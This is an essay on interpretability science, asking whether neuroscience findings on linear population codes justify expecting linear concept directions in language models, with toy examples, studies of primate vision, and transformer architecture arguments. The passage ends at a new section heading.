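# Whether neuroscience evidence should lead us to expect linear concepts in language models

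## What a linear code is, and who reasons from brains to language models

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. If it is right, a language model has one direction for gender, another for the choice between English and French, and perhaps another for truth. Adding a small amount of one direction to the model's activity would change that concept and leave the others alone. This would make it much easier for engineers to monitor a model for deception, or to correct it by changing its internal activity.

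The phrase is older than language models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found it in a 1976 cognitive science paper on the idea that people place numerical samples along a mental number line. They counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

Most of the evidence that language models represent concepts linearly comes from experiments on the models, but some researchers also look to the brain. Neuroscientists can often recover what an animal is seeing or about to do from a weighted sum of the activity of many neurons. The argument is that if brains code things linearly, artificial networks that do similar work probably do too. Whether that inference is sound depends first on what "linear" means, and people use the word in several ways.

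### Populations, decoders and the residual stream

Suppose an experimenter shows an animal a picture and counts how often each of a hundred neurons fires in a short window. The hundred counts can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A population code is the pattern of activity across many neurons, treated as such a point. Another picture produces another point, and the experimenter can then ask which pictures lie close together and along which line the points move when only one thing about the picture changes.

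For a long time, neuroscientists recorded one cell at a time and asked what it responded to. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) links the later move to studying populations with hardware that records many neurons at once, such as multi-electrode arrays, Neuropixels probes and calcium imaging. It calls the resulting view by its usual name, the neural population doctrine. Even indirect measurements such as functional MRI keep some of the geometry of population activity, because random projections roughly preserve the distances between points.

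Neuroscientists usually test what a population of neurons encodes with a linear decoder. The decoder multiplies each neuron's activity by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no variable, it then compares the sum with a threshold. The experimenter fits the weights on some recordings and tests them on others. If the decoder recovers the variable from the test recordings, the variable is linearly decodable. The weights define a direction in the space of neural activity, and the threshold defines a flat boundary at right angles to it.

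Language models contain the same kind of object. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of them, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, and later layers work from the total. Işık (2026), in Stanford slides on the hypothesis, writes this step as y = x + z, where x is the vector before the layer and z is what the layer adds. In the slides' example, a layer receives a vector for "Michael Jordan". A first matrix takes weighted sums of the vector to check for "Michael", for "Jordan" and for the two together. A simple nonlinearity turns those sums into something close to yes or no, and a second matrix converts the yeses into a vector for "plays basketball", which the layer adds to x.

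A readout is the operation by which the next layer, or the next set of neurons, extracts a variable from a population. When researchers fit a linear decoder to a model's residual stream, they usually call it a linear probe, but the arithmetic is the same as in neuroscience. Researchers can therefore easily use methods from one field in the other, but that doesn't mean a finding in one field holds in the other.

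### Four claims that share a word

Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the hypothesis widely believed folk wisdom and said he had quickly stopped asking whether it was true and tried to work out what it meant. He found at least three meanings in the literature. In the oldest, differences between word vectors are parallel, so king minus queen points the same way as man minus woman. In the second, a simple linear model can predict a concept from the network's activity. In the third, adding a steering vector to the activity changes one attribute of the output and leaves the others alone. He pointed out that there is no obvious reason why a concept that is linear in one of these senses must be linear in the others.

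With the question of scope added, "linear" covers four claims:

1. A weighted sum recovers the variable.
2. The variable's direction is the same in every context.
3. The system uses that direction.
4. All concepts are like this.

A toy example shows how far apart they can come. Let a population respond to pictures that differ in shape, s, which is +1 for a circle and −1 for a square, and in colour, c, which is +1 for red and −1 for blue. Let its activity be

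$$z = s\,e_1 + c\,e_2 + k\,s\,c\,e_3$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The number k sets how strongly the population responds to the combination of shape and colour, over and above its response to each.

The three vectors need not line up with single neurons. With three neurons, for example, they could be $e_1 = (1, 2, 2)/3$, $e_2 = (2, 1, -2)/3$ and $e_3 = (2, -2, 1)/3$. The activity of neuron 1, measured from its resting level, is then (s + 2c + 2ksc)/3, and the other two neurons have similar mixtures. None of the three responds to shape alone. Each responds to a combination of variables, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. But adding the activity of neuron 1, twice that of neuron 2 and twice that of neuron 3, then dividing by three, cancels the colour and combination terms and leaves exactly s. Shape is therefore perfectly decodable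 whatever the value of k.

Now take the concept direction for shape, meaning the vector by which activity changes when shape changes and all else stays fixed. Among red pictures, going from square to circle moves the activity by $2(e_1 + k\,e_3)$. Among blue pictures the same change moves it by $2(e_1 - k\,e_3)$. The cosine between the two directions, which is the parallelism of the concept across the two contexts, is

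$$\frac{1-k^2}{1+k^2}$$

| k | Best linear decoder for shape | Cosine between shape directions in red and blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% correct | 1 |
| 0.5 | 100% correct | 0.6 |
| 1 | 100% correct | 0 |
| 2 | 100% correct | −0.6 |

At k = 1 the shape direction in red is at right angles to the shape direction in blue, yet the decoder still makes no mistakes, because fitting it on pictures of both colours gives the average of the two directions, in which the $e_3$ parts cancel. We therefore can't distinguish k = 0 from k = 1 by decoding accuracy alone. The difference matters a good deal in practice, since a decoder fitted on one colour transfers worse to the other as the cosine between the two directions falls.

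A large k can be useful, because a code with constant directions (k = 0) is wrong for some tasks. At k = 0 the four pictures sit at the corners of a flat square, with red circle opposite blue square, and no straight line separates that diagonal pair from the other. A system that had to treat red circles and blue squares alike, and the other two pictures differently, could not do it with a weighted sum and a threshold. With any k other than zero, the direction $e_3$ separates the two pairs.

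Whether the system uses a feature is also a separate question. Suppose the next stage takes only the sum along $e_2$, because it only has to react to colour. An experimenter can still decode shape perfectly, even though shape plays no part in what the system does. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which tries to apply lessons from neuroscience to AI, notes a standing concern in the study of brains that an experimenter's success in decoding information may indicate nothing about whether the neural population uses it.

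The remedy is to intervene by changing activity along a direction and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. In the toy example, subtracting $2e_1$ from the response to a red circle is meant to turn it into the response to a red square. The result is $-e_1 + e_2 + k\,e_3$, but a real red square produces $-e_1 + e_2 - k\,e_3$. The edit is off by $2k$ along $e_3$, so unless $k$ is zero, it leaves the system in a state that none of the four pictures would cause. If the next stage uses only $e_1$, the intervention will still look like a success. If it also uses $e_3$, the behaviour may be strange. An intervention along a fixed direction therefore tests both whether the next stage uses that direction and whether the concept's direction stays the same across pictures, and a failure does not show which condition failed.

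No result about shape could establish that all concepts are like this, and neither could many results about variables that researchers chose because they were easy to define.

### The strong form, the weak form and a testable one

The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that networks represent features as directions, where "feature" means roughly what "concept" means here. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished two readings of this. In the weak form, "some or many" of the features that a network uses correspond to directions, and in the strong form "all (or the vast majority of)" the features do. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thought that considerable evidence supported the weak form and that the strong form was probably false. In a later review of the essay, Smith regretted the caution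 and said that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". In a separate comment, for readers who had doubted the claim about evidence for the weak form, Smith restated that form more modestly, saying that one can often find networks that represent something with a linear direction.

Lee and colleagues repeat the distinction but shorten it to "all" and "some", dropping "the vast majority", which is harder to refute than "all". One counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all features, and counterexamples exist. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, and moving a model's activity around the circle changed its output as they had predicted. Refuting a claim about the vast majority of features would require a way to count them, and nobody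 has an agreed one. Smith also uses coloured shapes to illustrate this difficulty. If a network stores three colours and three shapes separately, it has six features, but a method that searches for directions may return nine, one for each coloured shape. The share of features that is linear therefore depends on which list one starts from.

The weak form, by contrast, says only that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues complain that this is nearly impossible to refute, because whenever a feature turns out not to be linear, a defender can reply that the claim never covered it. They propose to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, since a testable claim has to name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

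Models differ in training data and architecture, so finding linear structure in one model doesn't guarantee finding it in its successor. The layer matters because the existing mathematical arguments for linear structure cover only the last layer, just before the model picks its next word, while probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. The dataset matters because the same word vectors solved 75% of one set of analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", but fewer than 30% of a larger and more varied set.

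An experiment on the board game Othello shows why a claim about linearity should name the feature. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to a small GPT model that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes trained to tell black stones from white were 62% to 75% accurate. Probes trained to tell the stones of the player to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours") reached 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other. But "mine" is the product of the stone's colour and the mover's colour, just as sc is the product of shape and colour in the toy example. A weighted sum can recover such a product easily from a code even when one of the factors is hard to recover. If the experimenters had tested only black against white, their result would have looked like reasonable evidence against linearity.

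Lee and colleagues also ask researchers to say whether a claim concerns the formation of a representation or its use. For formation, the definition requires a matrix W and an offset b such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,\text{loss}\left(W\,z(x) + b,\; y(x)\right)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Here z(x) is the activity at the chosen layer for input x, y(x) is the true value of the feature, D is the distribution of inputs, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. The condition is that some linear decoder does well enough on average. To show that the model uses the feature, the researcher must specify an intervention on the activity, carry it out, and find that the model's output changes as it would have if the feature itself had been different.

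This improves on the slogan, and the results that Lee and colleagues tabulate, which range from straight directions to rings and spirals, are easier to understand when sorted this way. But a concept can pass the formation test without having the same direction in every context. In the toy example, shape passes with no error for every value of k, including k = 1, where its directions in the two colours have nothing in common. A constant direction is required only if the researcher chooses an intervention that adds the same vector in every context, so anyone who claims that the direction is constant has to test that separately.

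### Who looks to the brain, and for what

The best-known borrowing from neuroscience is representation engineering. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a distinction that cognitive neuroscientists draw between two ways of explaining thought. The Sherringtonian view, named after Charles Sherrington, a physiologist who studied reflexes, explains thought by specific neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after John Hopfield, who showed how distributed networks could compute, explains it by representational spaces, which whole populations of neurons implement, and by movement within those spaces. Zou and colleagues judged that the Hopfieldian view had shown more promise for explaining higher cognition. They considered most work on the inner mechanisms of AI models Sherringtonian in spirit and thought it was time to try the other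 approach.

They thus take their unit of analysis from the brain, concluding that one should study patterns of activity across the network before single neurons or circuits. That conclusion doesn't require the patterns to be linear, and neither does the Hopfieldian view. Its defenders talk about basins of attraction, trajectories and rings, most of which are not straight.

Zou and colleagues introduce linearity only when they choose a method. Their basic procedure has three steps, which they liken to those of a brain-imaging study: design stimuli that bring out a concept such as honesty, record the network's activity, and build a linear model. For the last step, they usually take pairs of recordings, subtract one from the other, and extract the direction along which the differences vary most, which they call the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 stimuli are typically enough. To score a new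 text, they multiply the network's activity on that text by the reading vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. The comparison with brain imaging is about the procedure and doesn't establish whether the code is linear. They also warn that such reading techniques show only a correlation, and that a causal claim needs experiments that stimulate or suppress the activity.

Their paper did the most to popularise the analogy with neuroscience, but one of its findings fits poorly with the idea that each concept has a single fixed direction. To control a model, they first tried adding the reading vector, which pushes activity the same way whatever the input. They then tried contrast vectors, which they computed afresh for each input by running it through the model with two opposed prompts and taking the difference. The contrast vectors worked significantly better, as one would expect if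 k were above zero for these concepts, so that the right direction changed with the context. This isn't proof, because a vector made for one input may have other advantages, such as a better length.

A looser version of the inference has circulated since 2023. People who argue this way treat the fact that linear methods work tolerably well in neuroscience as one of many circumstantial reasons to think that networks are mostly linear inside. The other reasons come from artificial networks: linear probes pick up a fair amount of signal, erasing a subspace often removes a concept, and people can merge models by averaging their weights. They don't explain why brains and networks should be alike in this respect. They also admit that human researchers may be better at noticing linear structure, in which case linear methods would succeed in both fields because of the researchers' own abilities.

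Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) offer the most developed comparison of language in brains and in models, but they mostly reason from models to brains. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, a perspective article in *Neuron*, they argue that language models are plausible models of how the brain handles language. They say the two systems differ in circuit architecture, learning rule, objective and training data, but share a "representational format", by which they mean a distributed, high-dimensional population code.

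A shared format in this sense requires only that information lie in patterns across many units, so it is compatible with any value of k, and with rings and spirals. The article does make a stronger claim about language models, that they encode syntactic, semantic and other structures along specific directions, but it supports that claim with research on language models and word vectors. A reader who cited the article as brain evidence for linear concepts in models would therefore be citing evidence that came from models. Nastase and colleagues also caution that the ability to decode a grammatical category from a model does not show that the category drives the model's computations. They draw king, queen, man and woman as a neat parallelogram, in brains and models alike, but call the drawing a gross oversimplification because context shifts what each word means.

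In the article, a linear mapping from a language model's activity also predicts the activity of human language areas, even for words that the researchers left out when they fitted the mapping. This is good evidence that the two geometries resemble each other, but no evidence that either represents concepts as straight directions. A linear mapping can turn a circle into an ellipse, so if both systems arranged the days of the week in a ring, the mapping would fit well even though both codes were curved.

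The people who cite the brain use it in different ways, and none of the three arguments, as it stands, shows that findings about neurons justify expecting linear concepts in models. A better argument has to start from a specific finding, such as that neurons in some area have a constant direction for some variable, and can't conclude more than that finding supports. For example, if a variable can be decoded from brain activity, that is at most a reason to expect that it can be decoded from a model.

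The argument from brains to language models also depends on two conditions. First, the brain finding must be representative, meaning that linear codes are common among the variables that brains handle, not just among those that neuroscientists choose to study, can measure with a weighted sum, and publish. Second, whatever causes the brain to have linear codes must also operate in language models. If the cause is that a neuron can do little more than sum its inputs, the argument applies to a transformer only if its layers are limited in the same way. If the cause is peculiar to living tissue, such as the energy a neuron uses to fire, then even a representative finding about brains would give no reason to expect linear codes in a model.

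## The argument from neurons that sum their inputs

One reason to expect linear codes in the brain concerns the neurons that have to use them. In the textbook picture, a neuron multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of the synapse that carries it, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. A linear decoder does the same arithmetic. The argument from this to linear codes has three steps:

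1. A neuron at the next stage roughly computes a weighted sum of its inputs and compares it with a threshold.
2. If one such sum recovers a variable, a single neuron at the next stage can use it immediately. If no sum recovers it, the brain has to transform the code first, which takes extra neurons and extra time.
3. Learning should therefore put the variables that the next stage needs into a form that a weighted sum can recover.

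The benefit in the second step applies to learning as well as to use. *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain* describes cells in the visual cortex of macaques that respond to a face whatever its position or size. If the next brain region links such a response to a reward, the animal doesn't have to learn the link again for each view of the same face.

The first two steps concern mechanism and resource use. The third is a prediction about what learning does, and it could be false even if the first two are true.

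### Predicting human recognition from monkey neurons

In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) tested whether weighted sums of neural activity could account for how well people recognise objects. They rendered 5,760 greyscale images from 64 three-dimensional models, eight from each of eight categories such as cars, faces and fruits. Each object appeared on a randomly chosen natural background, and in most images its position, size and pose also varied at random.

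The researchers showed the images to 104 people for a tenth of a second each. After each image, the participants chose one of eight answers, which were either object categories, individual cars or individual faces. Scoring each of the 24 labels at three levels of variation gave 72 tests. The researchers dropped the eight hardest face tests, on which people were guessing, and kept 64. Scores on these ranged from nearly perfect to little better than chance. People largely agreed on which tests were hard. The median correlation between one person's scores and the group's was 0.93, and the researchers used this level of agreement as the standard that a neural explanation had to meet.

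The researchers implanted electrode arrays in two macaques and recorded from 128 sites in V4, an intermediate visual area, and 168 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, which lies at the end of the pathway for recognising objects. Most sites picked up several neurons at once. The monkeys saw the same images but only had to keep their eyes on a dot.

Majaj and colleagues then compared 944 "linking hypotheses". Each specified a set of sites, a time window, and a type of decoder for turning the sites' activity into an answer. They fitted each decoder on some images, tested it on others, and checked whether it did well and badly on the same tests as people did.

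Every hypothesis based on raw pixels, a simulation of the first visual area (V1), the computer vision features tested, or V4 failed. Weighted sums of V4 activity did worse than people when the view of the object varied a lot, but beat people on some tests where it varied little. Recording more neurons could not have corrected this pattern, because it would have raised scores on both kinds of test. In a control experiment that kept every object at the centre of gaze, the rank correlation with human scores was −0.20 for V4 and 0.87 for IT, compared with 0.89 between one person and the group.

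IT did much better. The researchers averaged each site's firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared and took a weighted sum of these averages. With about a hundred sites or more, they could not statistically distinguish the resulting pattern from that of an individual person. The match did not improve when they tried more elaborate readouts that used finer time slices, preserved the trial-by-trial correlations between sites, or reserved the face tests for face-selective sites.

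Matching both people's accuracy and which tests they found hard would take more neurons than anyone had recorded. The researchers extrapolated that 529 recording sites would be enough if each site's activity were averaged over many presentations of an image. They doubled this to convert sites into single neurons and multiplied by 60 because a person sees each image only once, which gives about 60,000 neurons. They estimated that roughly 10 million neurons project out of IT, so 60,000 is not unreasonably large.

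This is good evidence that a weighted sum of IT activity is enough for this kind of recognition. But the experiment tested only weighted sums with a threshold and simpler rules that picked out a single site, so it couldn't show that the brain uses a weighted sum rather than something more complicated. It also couldn't show that any downstream neuron computes these sums, because the monkeys had no recognition task. The comparison depends on monkeys and people finding the same tests hard, and it uses averages over many images, which are easier to match than answers to individual images.

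*Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* (Jia, Hong and DiCarlo, 2021) combines a linking model of this kind with a model of how single IT neurons change with visual experience, and uses the two together to predict how unsupervised exposure alters what people recognise. This gives some reason to think the weighted sum is more than a convenient summary of one dataset.

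### What one area passes to another

If neurons sum their inputs, the activity of one area should affect the next through a limited set of weighted sums. Semedo and colleagues tested something close to this in *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace* (2019). They recorded simultaneously from V1 and the next area, V2, in anaesthetised macaques. After subtracting each neuron's average response to the stimulus, they tried to predict the remaining fluctuations in V2 from those in V1.

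A few directions in V1's activity space predicted V2 activity about as well as any linear model could. Predicting a second group of V1 neurons took more directions, so V2 activity did not simply reflect everything that V1 neurons shared. The directions that predicted V2 were also not the ones along which V1 varied most. Semedo and colleagues called this small set of directions a communication subspace. Changes in V1 activity along the other directions have little effect on V2, just as the next stage in the earlier toy system took only the sum along $e_2$ and ignored shape.

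The result supports the idea that a brain area can hold more than it passes on. It is weaker evidence that the areas communicate linearly, because the method fits a linear model and can only find linear relations. The fluctuations were also departures from an average response, and any smooth relation looks linear over a small enough range. V2 could therefore transform V1's activity in a strongly nonlinear way across different images and still appear linear when only the fluctuations around the average response to each image are analysed.

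### Whether a single neuron only sums

The argument starts from a model of a neuron as a single sum and a threshold, but real neurons receive their inputs on branching dendrites. Signals that arrive close together on one branch can amplify one another before they reach the cell body, so the effect of an input depends on which other inputs are active nearby.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured how much this makes a neuron differ from the textbook picture of a cell that sums its inputs. They simulated a pyramidal cell, the main type of excitatory neuron in the cortex, in detail and trained artificial networks to predict its spikes from its synaptic inputs, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks of five to eight layers to match the simulation well. NMDA receptors are responsible for much of the amplification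 in the dendrites, and when the researchers removed them from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

A neuron that computes as much as a network of several layers could extract variables that no weighted sum recovers. That would weaken the second step, since leaving a variable in a nonlinear format would be less of a disadvantage to the brain. But the number of layers measures how hard the neuron is to imitate, not how much useful computation it does. A network may need most of its layers to get the timing of spikes right. Over the 100-millisecond windows in which Majaj and colleagues counted spikes, a weighted sum could still approximate the neuron reasonably well. Dendrites therefore make the first step less certain but don't refute it.

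### Variables that no weighted sum recovers

Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, raise a more serious difficulty that would remain even if every neuron only summed its inputs. Most variables that matter to an animal are mixed up with what they call nuisance variables, which don't matter for the task at hand. Position is a nuisance variable when the task is to recognise an object, and lighting is one when the task is to judge a surface's colour.

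A small example shows the damage that a nuisance variable can do. Let s be +1 or −1 for the two possible orientations of an edge. Let n be +1 or −1 at random, depending on which side of the edge is the bright one. Suppose that one neuron's activity, measured from its resting level, is

$$r_1 = s\,n$$

For either orientation, $r_1$ is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. Its average is zero whatever s is, and $r_1$ alone reveals nothing about s. Now suppose that a second neuron reports the nuisance variable, so that $r_2 = n$. Since $n^2 = 1$, multiplying the two gives

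$$r_1 r_2 = s\,n^2 = s$$

The pair of neurons therefore determines s exactly, but no weighted sum of the two can recover it, because the two patterns for s = +1 sit at opposite corners of a square. A linear decoder failed for the same reason when the toy system had to treat red circles and blue squares alike.

Yang and colleagues describe a more realistic version. A simple edge detector in V1 responds most strongly to an edge at its preferred orientation when the edge's bright and dark sides match the detector's pattern, and most weakly when the two sides are swapped. Averaged over both cases, its response is the same for every orientation, but the spread of its responses depends on orientation. Squaring the response recovers the orientation, and the standard model of V1's complex cells includes this squaring step.

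If an experimenter always puts the bright region on the same side of the edge, n is fixed at +1, $r_1$ equals s, and the code looks linear, so the experimenter would not notice the problem. Yang and colleagues complain that many experiments leave out nuisance variables in this way, which simplifies the analysis but removes the difficulty that neural circuits exist to solve.

They also devised a test of whether an animal decodes nonlinearly. It uses the fact that neural activity and behaviour both vary from trial to trial, even when the correct answer stays the same. Let R be some function of the recorded activity, such as the product of two neurons' responses, and let $\hat{s}$ be the animal's estimate of s. If the brain makes the best possible use of the information, then

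$$\text{Corr}(R, \hat{s} \mid s) = \frac{d'_R}{d'}$$

The left-hand side is the correlation between R and the animal's choice across trials with the same correct answer. On the right, $d'_R$ measures how well R alone distinguishes the possible stimuli, and $d'$ measures how well the animal distinguishes them. The more informative a quantity is, the more strongly it should correlate with the choice. If the brain used only a weighted sum in a task like the edge example, single neurons would correlate with the choice and products of neurons would not. In the paper's simulations, the test distinguished the two kinds of decoding.

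They applied it to V1 recordings from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a grating and judged whether its orientation came from a narrow or a wide range. A good strategy is to answer "wide" if the orientation is far from the average in either direction, which amounts to squaring the deviation and applying a threshold. Orientation can be decoded linearly from V1 activity, so the best readout for this task should be roughly quadratic in that activity.

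The researchers removed whatever a linear decoder could extract, then looked at squares and products of the remaining activity. Those squares and products carried information about the correct answer, and the ones that carried more tracked the monkey's choice more closely. The correlation between the predicted and measured values was 0.65 for squares and 0.53 for products in one monkey, and 0.83 and 0.72 in the other. They estimated from the slopes of these relations that the monkeys' decoding was 75% and 96% efficient.

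Yang and colleagues shuffled the data in two ways to find where the nonlinear information came from. Removing the correlations caused by the neurons' own noise left the result intact. Breaking the link between neurons caused by the grating's changing orientation, the nuisance variable, reduced the correlations for squares and products to between 0.04 and 0.11. Experimenters can separate these two sources of variation, but a readout neuron receives only their combined effect. Azeredo da Silveira and Berry (2014) made this point about a similar distinction in *High-Fidelity Coding with Correlated Neurons*.

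A choice-related signal in V1 could partly reflect feedback from later areas, and Yang and colleagues expect their test to be of little use for complicated tasks such as recognising objects. The result still shows that an animal can make good use of a variable that a linear decoder cannot fully recover from the area under study.

But V1 is many synapses away from the eye movement the monkey answers with. Each neuron along the way could sum its inputs and apply a threshold, and the whole chain would still be nonlinear. Yang and colleagues model the final step as a weighted sum of transformed responses. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Majaj and colleagues, who found that weighted sums of activity worked for IT, at the end of the pathway, but not for V4. The two studies suggest that a variable needs a linear format shortly before the brain acts on it, but not earlier.

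### The same argument from a transformer's wiring

Elhage and colleagues made this argument for artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), so it doesn't depend on biological neurons. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng quote the passage in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). A typical layer is a linear function followed by a nonlinearity, so if one layer represents a feature linearly, a neuron in the next can select that feature and respond to it. Elhage and colleagues said the model could not do this in a single step if the representation were nonlinear.

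We can check the premise for a transformer by looking at its design. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, here with one hidden layer), which processes each token separately. Both read the residual stream through weight matrices. Every hidden unit in the MLP first takes a weighted sum of the stream. An attention head also takes weighted sums, first to compute which earlier tokens are relevant and then to select what to copy from them. A head can copy one variable and leave the rest behind only if a linear map can separate that variable from the rest.

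The output is the strictest case because the model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the final state of the residual stream, with no hidden layer in between. Anything that affects the choice of token must be available to weighted sums by then.

The first step of the argument is thus known to be true of individual units in a transformer, but for biological neurons it is a disputed approximation. Anyone making the readout argument for language models can start from the published architecture without relying on neuroscience.

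The residual stream adds a consideration that has no close counterpart in the cortex. Each layer adds its output z to the existing vector x, so a later unit with weights w receives

$$w \cdot (x + z) = w \cdot x + w \cdot z$$

If an early layer writes a variable along some direction, a weighted sum can still recover it many layers later, as long as no layer in between has written over that direction. A layer can also raise or lower the variable by a fixed amount without computing its current value. This would not work on a curved code, because the vector that moves activity one step around a ring depends on where on the ring the activity already is. Additive updates therefore make linear representations convenient for information that many layers share.

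Normalization has a less clear effect. Before each block reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, so only the vector's direction affects what the block receives. This doesn't clearly support storing concepts as directions, because rescaling preserves a ring of directions just as well as two opposite ones.

Rescaling the stream also makes readings depend on one another. Suppose the stream is $e_1 + e_2$ and the model rescales it to length 1. A unit that reads along $e_1$ receives 0.71. If the second variable triples, making the stream $e_1 + 3e_2$, the same unit receives 0.32, although the first variable has not changed. The sign stays the same, so a yes-or-no variable coded as plus or minus remains easy to read, but the unit does not receive the exact value of a graded quantity.

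The second step of the argument is weaker in a transformer than it first appears, since a unit is limited to one weighted sum but a block is not. Suppose the stream contains $r_1 = sn$ and $r_2 = n$ from the edge example, each along its own direction. An MLP with two hidden units can recover s:

$$s = \max(0,\; r_1 + r_2) + \max(0,\; -r_1 - r_2) - 1$$

When s is +1, the two inputs are equal, so their sum is 2 or −2 and one of the hidden units outputs 2. When s is −1, the inputs cancel and both units output 0. Subtracting 1 from the sum of the two units' outputs therefore gives s in every case. The second matrix of the MLP can then add s to the stream along a new direction, where any later layer can recover it with a weighted sum. Many recent models have gated units, which make such operations even easier by multiplying one weighted sum by a function of another.

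A nonlinear format therefore adds one block of delay and uses a few hidden units. Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers with about 11,000 hidden units in each MLP, so a model of this size can keep many variables in a nonlinear format until they are used. A linear format has a much larger advantage for variables that are used in every layer or in the very next operation.

### How much room a linear format takes

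A format that takes little computation to use may need many dimensions to store. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k of them are active at once. They assume that the layer's activity is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each active feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength. This assumption doesn't guarantee that a weighted sum of the layer's activity can recover each feature, because the vectors of other active features may interfere.

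If the decoder can be any algorithm, results from the 2000s in the field of compressed sensing show that a number of dimensions proportional to

$$k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

is enough. The decoder in this case searches for the combination of features with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed activity. A single layer of a network can't be expected to carry out such a search. If the decoder has to be a weighted sum, Garg and colleagues prove that the layer needs at least on the order of

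$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, and that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ are enough. The requirement grows roughly with the square of the number of active features when the decoder is linear, but only in proportion to that number when it is not.

Their proof that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough uses random vectors, and its constants are explicit, so one can put numbers into it. Suppose that feature strengths lie between −1 and 1 and that readings must be accurate to within 0.5, which is enough to tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present. It then suffices to have $4\ln(m)\,k^2/0.5^2$ dimensions:

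| Stored features (m) | Active at once (k) | Dimensions that suffice for linear decoding | k ln(m/k), for nonlinear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5 | 5,500 | 61 |
| 1 million | 10 | 22,100 | 115 |
| 1 million | 20 | 88,400 | 216 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 33,200 | 184 |

The last column leaves out a constant factor, so its numbers are useful only for comparison with one another. Going from ten active features to twenty quadruples the number of dimensions needed for linear decoding and slightly less than doubles the number needed for nonlinear decoding. Storing a thousand times as many features raises the number needed for linear decoding by only half. A layer can therefore hold far more linearly readable features than it has dimensions, as long as few are active together.

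The residual stream of Llama 2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, fewer than any row of the table requires. But the bounds cover the worst case, in which the decoder must work for every combination of k features, including those that interfere most. With random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 1/64, and because the overlaps differ in sign, ten active features typically change a reading by only about 0.05. Even the largest error among a million features would usually be about 0.25. These figures are rough, because features in real text don't occur in random combinations, but they suggest that a linear format can work in practice even where the worst-case guarantee fails.

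Garg and colleagues also show that giving each decoder a bias and a simple activation function doesn't change how fast the requirement grows. The result covers a single hidden unit but doesn't establish what a two-layer decoder, such as a whole MLP block, can do.

They also observe that a layer can take only as many weighted sums as it has neurons, which limits the readout argument. If the stream held a million features, an MLP in Llama 2-7B, with its 11,000 hidden units, would have enough for only about one feature in a hundred to have its own. The rest would have no unit to read them individually, so the saving that the argument relies on wouldn't arise for them at that layer.

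### Where the argument supports a linear format

The readout argument gives good reason to expect a network to represent a variable linearly just before using it, especially if many later units use it, but little reason to expect this for variables that the network is still computing, is holding for later, or never uses in isolation. In a language model, the case for linearity should therefore be strongest for a variable in the layers just before the one that uses it, and for anything that directly determines the next word. A probe that fails in early layers and succeeds only in later ones is consistent with the argument.

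The argument also concerns how a concept is read out, so it doesn't establish that the concept has one constant direction. In the toy system of shapes and colours, a neuron at the next stage could have read shape with a single weighted sum even when the directions of shape in red and in blue were at right angles. Garg and colleagues prove that even when each feature adds a fixed vector to the activity, that vector can be almost at right angles to the one that best reads the feature out, although the two must nearly coincide if both have a length close to 1. So an engineer who finds a good probe for deception hasn't necessarily found the direction to subtract to remove it.

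Once we know how a transformer is wired, only the third step needs experimental evidence. Majaj and colleagues show that one learning system, the primate visual system, ended up with a linear format close to where the animal would use it. This is a useful precedent, but it covers only one family of variables in vision. The reason to expect the same in a language model comes mostly from the model's own weight matrices.

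Steering experiments suggest that language models represent some variables more linearly than others, as one would expect if the pressure towards linearity is uneven. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the chat version of Llama 2-7B. For each behaviour, he averaged the differences in activity between paired examples with and without it, then added the resulting vector to the model's activity. Steering worked reliably for some behaviours and poorly for others. It worked better where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and where the vector separated examples of the behaviour from counterexamples. Braun concluded that steering becomes unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. He studied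 one small model and did not test the readout argument's prediction that the reliably steered behaviours would be those that later layers were about to use.

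## The argument from untangling in the visual system

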